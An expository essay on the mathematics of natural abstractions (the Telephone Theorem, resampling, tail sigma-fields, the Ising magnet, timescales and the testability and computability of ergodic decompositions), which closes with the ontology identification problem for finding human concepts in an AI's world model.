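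This list of distinctions leaves out most of what people care about. If a vase in a closed room eventually breaks, the intact vase and its pieces occur in the same history, so they belong to the same component. The difference between them counts as lasting structure only if we choose a shorter timescale or a different system, such as a room with a more careful robot.

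## How is this related to abstraction as information that survives distance and resampling?

Wentworth calls a summary a *natural abstraction* if very different minds would all find it useful, such as the temperature of a toaster or the speed of a spinning gear. In 2021 Wentworth proposed that such summaries contain the information that reaches distant parts of the world, and in 2022 that they contain the information that appears in many places at once. Each proposal picks out a tail or invariant sigma-field, so we can use the earlier results to check Wentworth's theorems and, in one case, to fill a gap in a proof.

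### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of telephone, each player whispers to the next what they think they heard. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the message that the n-th player passes on. Each player hears only the previous message, so the messages form a Markov chain, although the transition probabilities may differ from player to player. Wentworth treats physical influence the same way. A toaster's heat reaches a thermometer across the room through many layers of air, and the state of each layer corresponds to a message in the chain.

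The *mutual information* I(M₀; Mₙ) is the average number of bits that Mₙ provides about M₀. It can't increase along the chain, because each player learns about M₀ only through the previous message. It can't fall below zero either, so it approaches a limit.

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem states that there are functions fₙ that carry the remaining information. Each fₙ(Mₙ) contains everything Mₙ reveals about M₀, and the difference between fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) goes to zero as n grows. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint between neighbouring messages. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to a 2023 critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, points out that fₙ(Mₙ) is the conditional distribution of M₀ given Mₙ.

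This makes the link to the tail sigma-field 𝓣 of the messages easy to see. Someone who knows Mₙ learns nothing more about M₀ from later messages, so

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁, …) → P(M₀ | 𝓣),

by the same convergence theorem that we used for mixing. If the mutual information is finite at some step, it follows that

I(M₀; Mₙ) → I(M₀; 𝓣).

The information that survives is therefore whatever the first message reveals about the tail, and it need not be invariant. For example, if every player swaps yes and no, anyone who knows their own place in the line can still recover the original answer, just as an observer can use the phase of the alternating source.

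The result can fail if the mutual information is infinite. Suppose the first message, M₀, is an endless list of fair coin flips, and each player deletes the first flip on the list they hear. Every message carries infinitely many bits about M₀, but by Kolmogorov's zero-one law the tail carries none.

It can also fail if the messages don't form a chain. The flips of a coin of unknown bias aren't a chain, because they all depend on a bias that no single flip contains. Any one later flip provides only 0.08 bits about the first, while the tail, which contains the bias, provides 0.28. Real-world information often skips links too. A player might forget the message and find it years later in a diary, and to apply the theorem we would have to count the diary as part of every message in between.

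### Conserved, lost or something in between

Wentworth has summarized the theorem by saying that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. That is true of a yes/no message that each player mishears with probability 0.01. The message's correlation with the original falls to 0.13 after 100 players and to less than 2 in a billion after 1,000.

But suppose the players become more careful, and the n-th one mishears with probability 1/(2(n + 1)²). This is 12.5% for the first player, 5.6% for the second and 3.1% for the third. The correlation then approaches 1/2, so even very distant messages agree with the original about three quarters of the time, although every player might mishear.

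The constraint between neighbouring messages may also never hold exactly. In one of Wentworth's examples, we cut two strings to match the length of one, discard the original, and do the same with each new string. If every cut adds an independent error of about 1 mm, the average length almost never stays the same from one generation to the next. But the changes shrink as the number of strings grows, and the average settles about 1 mm from the original length.

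The *Overview* also warns against reading the theorem as a claim that the surviving summary is small, and says Wentworth has sometimes read it that way. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the whole message survives, however long it is. The noiseless rotation is another example.

### Redrawing one variable at a time

The Telephone Theorem gives a separate summary for each chain. If we move away from a toaster upwards instead of sideways, we pass through different layers of air and may need different functions. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* replaces these with a single summary, using the following procedure:

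1. Start with many variables, a joint distribution for them, and one configuration, meaning a value for each variable.
2. Choose a variable at random, discard its value, and draw a new one from its distribution given all the others.
3. Repeat the second step many times, and see what the configuration still reveals about the one we started with.

We can work out a spinning gear's speed from the average motion of the atoms in any small patch. If we resample the velocities in one patch given those in the rest of the gear, their average will still match the gear's speed, because the other patches determine it. Resampling erases the jiggling of individual atoms because that information isn't stored in the other patches.

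This procedure is called a *Gibbs sampler*, and statisticians use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. Redrawing a variable doesn't change the joint distribution, so if the first configuration comes from that distribution, the sequence of configurations is a stationary process with its own ergodic decomposition.

For any function f of the configuration, let Kf be its expected value after one update. If updates never change f, then Kf = f, which makes f an *eigenvector* of K with eigenvalue 1. The converse also holds for functions with finite variance, because the average squared change in f during an update is 2E[f²] − 2E[f · Kf], which is zero when Kf = f. Resampling therefore conserves exactly the information in the invariant sigma-field of the Gibbs sampler. In a comment on *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, Wentworth credits the link between conserved quantities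 and eigenvalue 1 to a paper by Baez and Fong, and describes it as one of the ideas that led to resampling.

For the sampler, invariant and tail information are the same. Redrawing a variable replaces f by its average given the other variables, and repeating this for the same variable has no further effect. K is a weighted average of such operations, so its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. This rules out a clock like the alternating source, which would require the eigenvalue −1.

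Redrawing a variable conserves whatever we can work out from the others, so resampling conserves the information we could recover after losing any single variable. This can include too much information. If the variables come in identical pairs, for example, resampling conserves everything, even though each fact appears in only two variables. The *Overview* therefore recommends studying information that survives when we redraw several variables at once.

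If the sampler can redraw any finite group of variables, it conserves only the information we could still recover after losing any finite number of them, which is the tail sigma-field of the original collection. So when the variables are observations in time, resampling gives the tail version of the proposal. The resampling conserves a coin's unknown bias, the phase of the alternating source and the entire history of the noiseless rotation.

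### What the resampling theorem proves

The main claim of *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is that distant variables are independent once we condition on everything the sampler conserves. Wentworth aims for "physics-level rigor" in the post and warns that its proofs probably contain subtle errors. One step relies on a theorem that interactions between neighbours remain local after conditioning, but he later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that its proof was wrong.

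The main claim doesn't need it if we use the version that redraws finite groups of variables. By Berti and Rigo's theorem, conditioning on the tail almost always gives a mixing law, under which any fixed event is nearly independent of everything sufficiently far away. This holds for every direction at once, because in any sequence of separate layers, only finitely many layers contain variables from a given finite group. For the same reason, the tail contains every summary from the Telephone Theorem.

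Ergodic theory also helps explain what the sampler's final configuration means when there are infinitely many variables, a question the *Overview* raises. The sampler may never settle on one configuration, but because the eigenvalues of K lie between 0 and 1, the expected value of f after t updates converges to its expected value given the conserved information. We can therefore define the "final" configuration as a fresh draw from the component that contains the initial configuration.

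When one variable is resampled, whether we can recover a fact from the remaining variables depends only on which events have probability zero. As with ergodic components, the choice of prior therefore doesn't matter unless one prior gives probability zero to something that another allows. This weakens an objection by a reviewer of *Abstractions as Redundant Information* that resampling depends on the observer because someone has to supply the probabilities for each redraw.

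The choice of variables is a bigger problem. Suppose two particles are always in the same half of a box and behave the same way in both halves. If we describe them by their positions, either position reveals which half they are in, so resampling always conserves that information. If we instead describe them by their centre of mass and the displacement between them, only the centre of mass reveals the half. Resampling the centre of mass is equally likely to put the particles in either half, so the information is lost after a single update.

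Chan, Lang and Jenner raised this objection, and Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives us a strongly preferred way to divide the world into variables. The tail sigma-field supports part of this reply. We can divide the world into small separate patches and describe each patch however we like without changing the tail. But physicists often describe a large system by its centre of mass, which goes beyond describing each patch separately. So the theory has to assume that variables are local, much as the ergodic decomposition has to assume a time step.

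### A coin, a record and a stick

The smallest example in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* has two variables, a fair coin flip and a written record of it. If the record is always correct, redrawing either variable given the other returns the same value, so one bit survives any number of resamplings.

Now suppose the record is wrong 10% of the time, so that its correlation with the coin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. We redraw the coin and the record alternately, starting with the coin. Each new value has a 90% chance of matching the value we drew it from, so each update multiplies the correlation with the original record by 0.8. After 100 updates the correlation is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. If we instead choose which variable to redraw at random, we sometimes redraw the same one twice in a row. The largest eigenvalue below 1 is then 0.9, so the correlation still vanishes, but more slowly.

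In a second example, we measure a stick 10,000 times, with an independent error of about 1 mm each time. We redraw the length of the stick given the measurements, then all the measurements given the length, and repeat. Each redraw moves the length, or the average measurement, by about 1 mm/√10,000 = 0.01 mm in a random direction. After 100 rounds the length has typically drifted by 0.14 mm, which is much less than the error in one measurement. After a million rounds it has typically drifted by 14 mm.

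For n measurements and t rounds, the drift is about √(2t/n) mm. We lose all information about the length if we fix n and let t grow, but none if we fix t and let n grow, because the drift then goes to zero. Wentworth knew that the order of the limits mattered but left it unresolved, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". Using the tail sigma-field settles the order by starting with infinitely many variables.

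### Nothing survives in a finite system

That choice has a drawback when a system has finitely many variables and every configuration has positive probability, because resampling then conserves no information about the configuration. The sampler can turn any configuration into any other by changing one variable at a time. A conserved function keeps the same value through every change, so it must be constant.

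*Abstractions as Redundant Information* acknowledges this, adding that in practice the sampler can take extremely long to forget its starting point, often exponentially long in the number of variables. But the theorem concerns infinite systems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, objected that the theorem therefore can't explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. Soares also found an infinite example in which the mutual information differs from the limit of its values in finite approximations.

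Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly argued that if only information that travels infinitely far counted as an abstraction, the speed of a gear, one of Wentworth's main examples, wouldn't qualify. The speed matters to somebody a few feet away, but noise erases all information about it before the gear's effects reach another galaxy. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed finite versions and later said these had been harder to find than expected.

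I think this is the most important objection to the theorems, and it applies equally to the proposal that an agent should model the tail. An infinite system can still be a useful idealization of a large finite one, as physicists have found with magnets.

### The magnet

The *Ising model* puts a spin of +1 or −1 at every point of a square grid. On a finite grid, the probability of a configuration is proportional to

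exp((a − d)/T),

where a is the number of neighbouring pairs that agree, d is the number that disagree, and T is the temperature. To redraw a spin, we only need to know its four neighbours. At T = 2, the new spin is +1 with probability 0.98 if all four neighbours are +1, and with probability 0.88 if three of them are.

On an infinite grid, every configuration has probability zero, so we consider all the laws that obey this redrawing rule. Above a temperature of about 2.27, only one law obeys it, and its tail is trivial. Below that temperature, two of the laws have trivial tails, one in which most spins are +1 and one in which most are −1. Michael Aizenman and Yasunari Higuchi proved independently around 1980 that every other law is a mixture of these two.

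The *magnetisation* is the limit of the average spin over larger and larger squares. In the equal mixture at T = 2, it is either +0.91 or −0.91, by a formula that Lars Onsager announced in the 1940s. Changing finitely many spins doesn't affect the magnetisation, so the event that it is positive is a tail event. This event has probability 1/2, and the tail contains no other information.

The sign of the magnetisation explains why distant spins agree. Two spins a million steps apart are equal with probability 0.92, but they are almost independent once we know the sign. We can also surround one spin with increasingly large square rings and treat them as the messages in a game of telephone. We can't infer the sign with certainty from any ring, but we can infer it more reliably as the rings grow, and the information they carry about the central spin approaches 0.74 bits.

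This bit does not last forever on any finite grid, because the sampler eventually reverses the magnetisation. But first it must form a boundary between positive and negative regions that stretches across the grid, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the grid's width. The infinite model treats this extremely long time as forever, which makes the bit easy to identify.

In the magnet, the components are again the corners of a set of laws, but the set now contains all the laws with the same redrawing rule instead of all the stationary laws. These corners have trivial tails, and physicists call them *pure states*. The rule determines this set, so observers who agree on the rule will agree on the pure states.

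A pure state can vary from place to place. If neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, a cold grid settles into one of two checkerboard patterns, and moving the grid one step sideways swaps them. This is the spatial version of the alternating source. Roland Dobrushin showed in 1972 that a very cold three-dimensional magnet can have a flat boundary between its positive and negative regions at any height, and the tail then contains the boundary's position.

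A commenter on *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* suggests that many everyday properties work like this. The colour of a material, for example, stays the same as long as the material doesn't melt or otherwise change phase. The commenter hadn't managed to prove a general result.

### The Lightcone Theorem

In 2023 Wentworth proposed a different starting point, the Lightcone Theorem, which holds exactly for finite systems. Suppose each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours on some graph. We start the sampler from a configuration X⁰ with the correct joint distribution and update it T times, each time redrawing some variables that aren't neighbours of each other. The result, Xᵀ, has the same distribution as X⁰. The theorem is that, given X⁰, variables in Xᵀ at least 2T steps apart on the graph are independent.

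This is because an update can carry the effects of a random draw only from a variable to its neighbours. After T updates, the effects of any draw have spread fewer than T steps, so no draw can affect both of two variables 2T steps apart, and they have only X⁰ in common.

X⁰ is a poor summary, however, because it contains as many variables as the system itself. Wentworth therefore kept only the part of X⁰ that helps to predict Xᵀ. This part shrinks as T grows, because resampling erases more information about X⁰, but the theorem then guarantees independence only at greater distances. In a row of 1,000 variables, it guarantees nothing once T reaches 500, because no two variables are far enough apart. Wentworth left open how to approximate the summary and represent it efficiently.

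Little experimental work has tested which approximation would be useful. According to the *Overview*, Wentworth reported that attempts to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, "basically did not work", but that an attempt to find local ones in an image-generating network went well. The *Overview* suggests redrawing images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel to see whether the digit and the handwriting style survive, but it lists several problems with this idea.

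### A finite theorem and its repair

More recent work on finite systems often uses just two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, each of which can be a large group of simpler variables. For instance, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* splits 1,000 rolls of a die into two halves, and either half gives roughly the same information about the die's bias.

*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which Wentworth and David Lorell published in August 2025, considers a latent variable Λ such that X₁ and X₂ each give nearly all the information about Λ that they give together. If we resample Λ using only X₂, then X₂ alone gives all the information that the two variables give about the new value. The post claimed that X₁ still gives nearly all of it, with an error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, at most nine times the original one.

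The proof shrank all the errors until the divergence behaved like a squared distance, then added three distances. If each is at most √ε, the total is at most 3√ε, and its square is at most 9ε. But Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that shrinking the errors this way also shrinks the probabilities. If two distributions give an outcome probabilities z and 2z, the outcome is twice as likely under one as under the other however small z becomes, so the approximation fails. Gillen and Harwood found a counterexample to the theorem, and later a family of examples in which the error grows by an unlimited factor. At one point Wentworth and Lorell thought this was probably "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

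By the end of October they had proved a replacement that uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the information that a single sample gives about which of two distributions produced it. This never exceeds one bit, so rare outcomes can't make it arbitrarily large. The replacement also covers the condition that X₁ and X₂ are nearly independent given Λ. A latent variable that meets all these conditions is a *natural latent*, which Wentworth and Lorell use to translate between agents. After the redraw, each error is at most five times the sum of the original errors.

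This repairs the resampling theorem but not everything that depended on it. In November 2025, *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reported that Harwood and Gillen were still trying to prove that whenever a natural latent exists, one nearly as good can be computed from the observations without any randomness. Copying X₁ or X₂ works well if the two are closely related, and using a constant works well if they are almost independent. The best of these three options has an error no greater than the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁), where H(X₁ | X₂) is the average uncertainty about X₁, in bits, left after we learn X₂.

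For the coin and its 10% unreliable record, copying either variable gives an error of 0.47 bits and a constant gives 0.53. Neither error is small compared with the one bit in the coin. In the numerical tests that Harwood describes, the best deterministic latent never seemed to be more than twice as bad as the best latent of any kind, but nobody had yet proved that this always holds.

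## What is left when time and data are finite?

The proposal conditions on information that lasts forever, so it may leave out every fact about a particular oak tree or firm, since oaks die and firms go bankrupt. If an oak falls, rots and leaves no trace, nobody could work out from observations in the far future whether it is alive today. The event that it is alive today is therefore not in the tail sigma-field, nor in the invariant sigma-field, which the tail contains. At most, an ergodic component describes oaks in general, such as how long they usually live. If the law of the whole world is ergodic, even these general facts are the same in almost every history, and the latent variable has only one possible value.

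The usual repair is to look for quantities that nearly last.

### A cat on two floors

Suppose a cat lives in a two-storey house and changes floors with probability 0.001 each minute. The cat's location is a mixing two-state Markov chain, so its invariant and tail sigma-fields are both trivial. Under the exact version of the proposal, there is only one component, in which the cat spends half its time on each floor.

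But anyone looking for the cat wants to know which floor it is on. It stays on one floor for 1,000 minutes on average, and the probability that it doesn't change floors in the next hour is 0.94. Write +1 for upstairs and −1 for downstairs. If the cat is upstairs now, the expected value a minute later is 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998, and after n minutes it is 0.998ⁿ. The cat is then upstairs with probability (1 + 0.998ⁿ)/2, which tells us how much information its present floor gives about its later one:

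| Minutes later | Probability of being on the same floor | Information about the later floor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.943 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.568 | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | 0.50002 | 0.0000000015 |

The floor works very well as a concept for a task that takes an hour, but it is useless for a forecast about next week. The exact proposal covers only the limit of infinite time and data, where nothing is left.

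The number 0.998 is an *eigenvalue* of the operator P, which replaces a function of the present state with its expected value one step later. (P and its counterpart for probabilities are both called the *transfer operator*.) A function f is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ if Pf = λf. As with resampling, conserved functions have eigenvalue 1. A function whose eigenvalue is just below 1 is approximately conserved. Its *timescale* is −1/ln λ steps, the time in which its expected value shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. For the cat's floor, that is about 500 minutes.

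This also works for things that end permanently. Suppose an oak dies with probability 0.01 each year and nobody replants it. The oak is dead in the only stationary distribution, but the function that equals 1 while the oak is alive and 0 afterwards has eigenvalue 0.99, which gives a timescale of about 100 years.

We can approximate tail information in the same way by looking for eigenvalues near the unit circle in the complex plane, including those near −1. The alternating source has eigenvalue −1. If it fails to switch once in a hundred steps on average, the eigenvalue becomes −0.98. The phase is then no longer tail information, but it still persists over a timescale of about 50 steps.

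### Finding the slow variables

An *almost-invariant set* is a group of states that the process rarely leaves. Suppose each floor of the house has two rooms. Each minute, the cat crosses to the other room on its floor with probability 0.3 or changes floors with probability 0.001. The chain now has four states, with eigenvalues 1, 0.998, 0.4 and 0.398. The eigenfunction for 0.998 is +1 in both upstairs rooms and −1 in both downstairs rooms, so we can identify the two floors from the transition probabilities alone. The eigenfunction for 0.4 separates the left-hand rooms from the right-hand ones, but its timescale is only about a minute.

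The second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, also limits how good a division can be. This chain has the same probabilities when it runs backwards. If we divide the states of any such chain into two sets, the probabilities of staying in each set for one more step add up to at most 1 + λ₂. Dividing the house by floor reaches this limit, with 0.999 + 0.999 = 1.998, while dividing it into left and right gives 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

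Chemists use this method to study how proteins move. They divide a molecule's possible shapes into small cells, run many short simulations, and count how often the molecule goes from each cell to every other cell within a fixed delay. The resulting table of transition probabilities is a *Markov state model*, and its largest eigenvalues and their eigenfunctions describe the slowest changes.

In 2011, Ignasi Buch, Toni Giorgino and Gianni De Fabritiis applied this method to benzamidine, a small molecule that binds to the digestive enzyme trypsin. They ran 495 simulations of 100 nanoseconds each, and in 187 of them the benzamidine entered the enzyme's binding pocket. They identified two long-lived intermediate states along the way. They also estimated that bound molecules escape at a rate of about 95,000 per second, so a molecule stays bound for about 10 microseconds on average, a hundred times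 the length of each simulation.

In laboratory experiments, however, the escape rate is only about 600 per second. The simulations total 50 microseconds, so at that rate we should expect at most 0.03 escapes. The chemists had enough data to find the slow variable, which is whether the molecule is bound, but not enough to measure how slowly it changes.

### Choosing a timescale

If a quantity is only approximately conserved, we have to decide how long it must last to count as conserved. The choice hardly matters in the house with four rooms, because the timescale is about 500 minutes for the floor and one minute for the room. Somebody planning ten minutes ahead and somebody planning three hours ahead will both treat the floor as fixed and the room as noise. The empty range between the two timescales is called a *spectral gap*, and any planning horizon well inside it gives the same division.

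Without a large gap between timescales, the division depends on the planning horizon. Suppose the cat lives in a corridor of 100 cells. Each minute it moves one cell left with probability 1/4 or right with probability 1/4, unless a wall blocks it. The longest timescales are about 4,050, 1,010, 450 and 250 minutes, and the rest follow without a large gap. The cat typically wanders five or six cells in an hour and 17 in ten hours, so someone planning ten hours ahead should divide the corridor into fewer zones than someone planning one hour ahead.

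If we can observe many copies of a system, we can measure when the ergodic description starts to work. *A hypothesis on ergodicity and the signal-to-noise paradox* (2023) suggests doing this for weather forecasts with the Thirumalai–Mountain metric, which researchers already use for earthquakes and fluids. The metric is the mean squared difference between each copy's average over time and the average over all copies. If many houses each have a cat, and we score +1 when the cat is upstairs and −1 when it is downstairs, the metric is about 0.96 after an hour, 0.57 after 1,000 minutes and 0.01 after 100,000 minutes. Each house behaves as if it had its own component while the metric is close to 1, but one ergodic law describes all the houses well once it is close to 0.

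Fluids have a large spectral gap. Molecules in air collide about every ten-billionth of a second, and a few collisions scramble their individual velocities. But collisions conserve energy, so a warm region can cool only by passing energy to its surroundings. In still air, a temperature ripple with a wavelength of 1 cm fades in about 0.1 seconds, while one with a wavelength of 1 m takes about 20 minutes, because the time grows with the square of the wavelength.

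The same applies to the other *hydrodynamic variables*, which are the amounts of conserved quantities, such as mass, momentum and energy, in each small region. Over large distances, they change far more slowly than almost anything else about the molecules. They also nearly form a closed system, so we can forecast them from their own present values. They describe which corner of a room is warm, whereas the exact invariants of an isolated gas include its total energy but not where that energy is. There is a gap in timescales between these variables and the molecular details, but not among the variables themselves, because ripples of every size have their own timescales. We can therefore use the gap to decide what kind of quantity to track, but not how finely to track it.

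A long timescale also doesn't make something important. Dust can stay on a shelf for months, but it matters less than a smoke alarm that sounds for a few minutes.

### Slow or stuck?

So far we have assumed that we know the transition probabilities. Suppose instead that a visitor who doesn't know them watches the house for an hour, and the cat stays upstairs. The visitor can't tell whether the cat rarely uses the stairs or somebody has shut the door to them. The house has one ergodic component if the door is open and two if it is shut.

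We can see how similar the two situations are using β(k), Shalizi and Kontorovich's measure of how much the infinite past affects forecasts of events at least k steps ahead. In a mixture, β(k) never falls below π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂) + …, because when the sequence comes from component i, the past reveals this and raises the probability of that component's block frequencies from πᵢ to 1.

If the door is shut and the cat is equally likely to be on either floor, β(k) is 0.5 for every k. If the door is open, β(k) = 0.5 × 0.998ᵏ, which is still 0.44 after 60 minutes but falls to 0.07 after 1,000. Over short times, the open house is therefore almost the same as a mixture of two components, which correspond to its almost-invariant sets.

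Watching a single house for longer doesn't reveal the mixture either, because with the door shut the visitor only ever sees the cat on one floor. The residual dependence is visible only across many runs.

The problem extends beyond two-state chains. Loh (2024), in *Approximation with Ergodic Processes and Testability*, shows that mixing, non-ergodic and periodic processes can each approximate any stationary process over finite time intervals. Without further assumptions, we therefore can't test whether a process is ergodic. This may do little harm to forecasting, because two laws that nearly agree on all the data an agent will ever see also nearly agree on the forecasts it can check. But the exact proposal can assign those laws completely different latent variables.

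### Do two runs come from the same component?

*Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (Ryabko, 2019) defines a distance between two processes by comparing the probabilities of all their blocks. For each block length k, we add up the differences and multiply the sum by 1/(k(k + 1)), then add the results for all k. In the distance between the two-state chain and the fair coin inside the machine from the earlier sections, single symbols contribute 0.25 and pairs contribute 0.14.

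If we replace the probabilities with observed frequencies, the estimate converges to the true distance for any two ergodic processes. But we still can't tell when to conclude that the processes are the same. An estimate of 0.01 might be falling to zero or might stay at 0.01, because ergodicity alone puts no limit on how slowly frequencies can converge.

*An impossibility result for process discrimination* (Ryabko, 2008) proves that no other test avoids this problem. For any test, we can construct a process that makes the test keep changing its answer when it compares two independent runs of that process.

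The construction resembles a climber on a ladder who, at each step, either goes up one rung or falls back to the bottom, and so rarely reaches the high rungs. On the low rungs, the process always prints a 1. On a band of higher rungs, it prints only 0s or only 1s, depending on a hidden switch. The switch is reset at random only after the climber gets past the band. Two runs look identical at first. Then, with probability close to 1/2, their switches differ, and for a long time they look like runs of two different processes. A test that can recognize different processes will eventually output "different". But the climbers occasionally get past the band and their switches are reset, so in the long run the two records look alike again. More switches higher up the ladder make this cycle repeat forever.

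The result holds even for *B-processes*, the limits of well-behaved Markov chains under a strict measure of distance. Ryabko's later book shows that several similar questions fall on opposite sides of the boundary:

| Answerable with long enough samples | Unanswerable in general |
|---|---|
| Which of two samples comes from a process closer to that of a third? | Do two samples come from the same process? |
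| Which samples belong together, if we know the number of groups? | How many groups are there? |
| When did the process change, if we know that it changed once? | Did the process change at all? |

An agent can learn to sort its records by component if it knows how many components they came from, but in general it can't discover that number from the records.

Independence is also hard to establish. The parts of a system must be nearly independent once we know the value of a natural latent. *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable* (Yao, 2026) considers tests of whether two streams of 0s and 1s, observed side by side, are independent, assuming that the pair is stationary and ergodic. If a test eventually detects every kind of dependence, there is a pair of independent streams for which the test's probability of a false alarm never settles below 1/2. This answers a question Ryabko left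 open.

Yao's proof uses streams that alternate between 0 and 1, except that two 0s come together once per cycle. Two such streams can be independent and have very long cycles of different lengths. In a record much shorter than these cycles, both usually alternate perfectly, and about half the time they are in step, like two copies of the same clock.

We can still estimate the total amount of dependence within one ergodic process. Let α(m) be the largest possible difference between P(A and B) and P(A) · P(B) when at least m steps separate the events A and B. For the cat, α(m) = 0.998ᵐ/4, and these values add up to about 125. If the cat used the stairs a tenth as often, the sum would be about ten times as large. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (Khaleghi and Lugosi, 2021) gives a method for estimating this sum from a single run, and the estimate grows without limit if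 the sum is infinite. The paper left open the case of φ-mixing, a stricter measure that involves conditioning on very rare events. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (2026) addresses that case. But these methods are right only in the limit, so an observer who sees the estimate growing can't know whether it will stop.

### What no program can compute

Even if we had a program that computes the probability of every block, and so needed no data, we might still be unable to compute the decomposition.

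V'yugin (2022), in *Ergodic theorems for algorithmically random points*, asks how long we must wait before the fraction of 1s is probably close to its limit. If the law is ergodic, a program can compute a sufficient waiting time, but for some mixtures no program can. V'yugin's example of such a mixture consists of chains like the cat's.

We can list every program that might compute a waiting time and give each one its own two-state chain. The chain never switches if its program never produces an answer. Otherwise, it switches so rarely that it probably stays in one state for the whole waiting time the program gives. The mixture gives these chains weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and we can compute its block probabilities to any accuracy by running the programs for a limited number of steps. But any waiting time a program gives is too short for its own chain, because the fraction of 1s is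 probably still 0 or 1 when that time ends and later moves to 1/2. To find out whether a chain has one component or two, we would have to know whether its program ever gives an answer. This is a version of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

*Uncomputably noisy ergodic limits* (2011) gives a similar example about how much of a history we need to see. If a program halts after s steps, its part of the mixture contains two repeating patterns: s ones followed by 3s zeros, and 3s ones followed by s zeros. If the program never halts, the patterns are all 0s and all 1s. There are two components either way, but the frequencies of 1s are 1/4 and 3/4 if the program halts and 0 and 1 if it doesn't. A stretch much shorter than s usually looks the same in both cases. We therefore can't compute how many symbols are enough to estimate the long-run frequency for the mixture over all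 programs.

Hoyrup (2012), in *Computability of the ergodic decomposition*, proves that even for a mixture of only two ergodic laws, P and Q, there are cases where no program can compute either law from P + Q. Suppose we replace 1% of P with Q and 1% of Q with P. Both laws change, but their sum stays the same. The new laws aren't ergodic, but there are ergodic laws as close to them as we like. So two pairs of ergodic laws can differ by a definite amount and still have almost the same sum, and we may not be able to identify the pair even from a very accurate approximation of the sum.

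Coronel, Frank and colleagues, in *Realizing semicomputable simplices by computable dynamical systems*, report a later result of Hoyrup's in which the average of the two laws is computable but neither law is. They also construct a computable deterministic system with exactly two ergodic laws, both uncomputable.

These examples rule out a method that works for every process. A method could still work for the processes an agent is likely to meet, such as a forest or an economy, which are unlikely to encode the halting problem.

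### What restores the guarantees

Most of these difficulties disappear if we know a limit on how slowly averages converge. Hoyrup shows that the decomposition is computable if all the components belong to an *effectively compact* class, such as the class of all coins. An ergodic law belongs to such a class exactly when a program can compute, without access to the law itself, how long its averages take to converge. Shalizi and Kontorovich assume a similar limit, a common bound on dependence. Nobel's *Hypothesis testing for families of ergodic processes* gives conditions for telling two families of processes apart, and applies them to families built from countably many uniformly ergodic families.

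Another helpful assumption is that we can compute the transfer operator well enough. A stationary law is a *fixed point* of this operator, meaning the operator leaves it unchanged. *Dynamics and Abstract Computability* (Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas, 2009) shows that, under this assumption, we can also compute any fixed point that is isolated from the others.

A fixed period of watching is enough to test whether the door is shut if the visitor knows a minimum probability that the cat changes floors each minute when the door is open. Suppose that minimum is 0.001. If the cat then stays on one floor for 3,000 minutes, the visitor can conclude that the door is shut, because this would happen at most 5% of the time with the door open. If the visitor knows only that the probability is greater than zero, no fixed period of watching can guarantee this 5% limit.

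With finite data, we therefore have to choose a timescale, as we do with approximate conservation, and the data alone can't justify the choice. Ryabko notes that we can't verify mixing assumptions against the general alternative of a stationary process, and that they are hard to judge informally. The timescale has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as how long oaks live or how strongly a molecule binds, or from the agent's own plans. An agent that plans only an hour ahead can treat the cat's floor as fixed whether or not the door is shut.

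## Does it help to find human concepts in an AI's world model?

Suppose we have settled on a timescale, and an AI has learned to predict its surroundings well. If we want it to do something about diamonds, we still have to find what represents a diamond in its model. This is the ontology identification problem, where an *ontology* is the set of things and states that a model uses to describe the world.

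De Blanc (2011) describes an early version of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model and its goal refers to things missing from the new model. In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four squares, but discovers the corridor has five. De Blanc's program searches for a translation between the two models that lets each simulate the other as accurately as possible. The best translation it found matches each end of the corridor with the same end in the other model, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

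Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a harder case. Programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei want an agent to make as much diamond as possible. The agent's model lists every atom and its bonds, and its goal is to maximize the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four others. Then the agent sees evidence of quantum physics. If it can only consider worlds built from indivisible atoms, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself built from such atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation, and it is hard to predict what it would do in ours.

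Arbital separates two difficulties. We might not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, or we might know exactly and still not know how the agent represents them. The second difficulty can arise long before anyone discovers new physics, because an agent might find a more efficient way to represent molecules. This difficulty affects nearly everything we care about because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, the things people value seem to exist only in high-level models, which leave out most physical detail.

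### When one agent's variable determines another's

Wentworth and Lorell ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. Their agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables.

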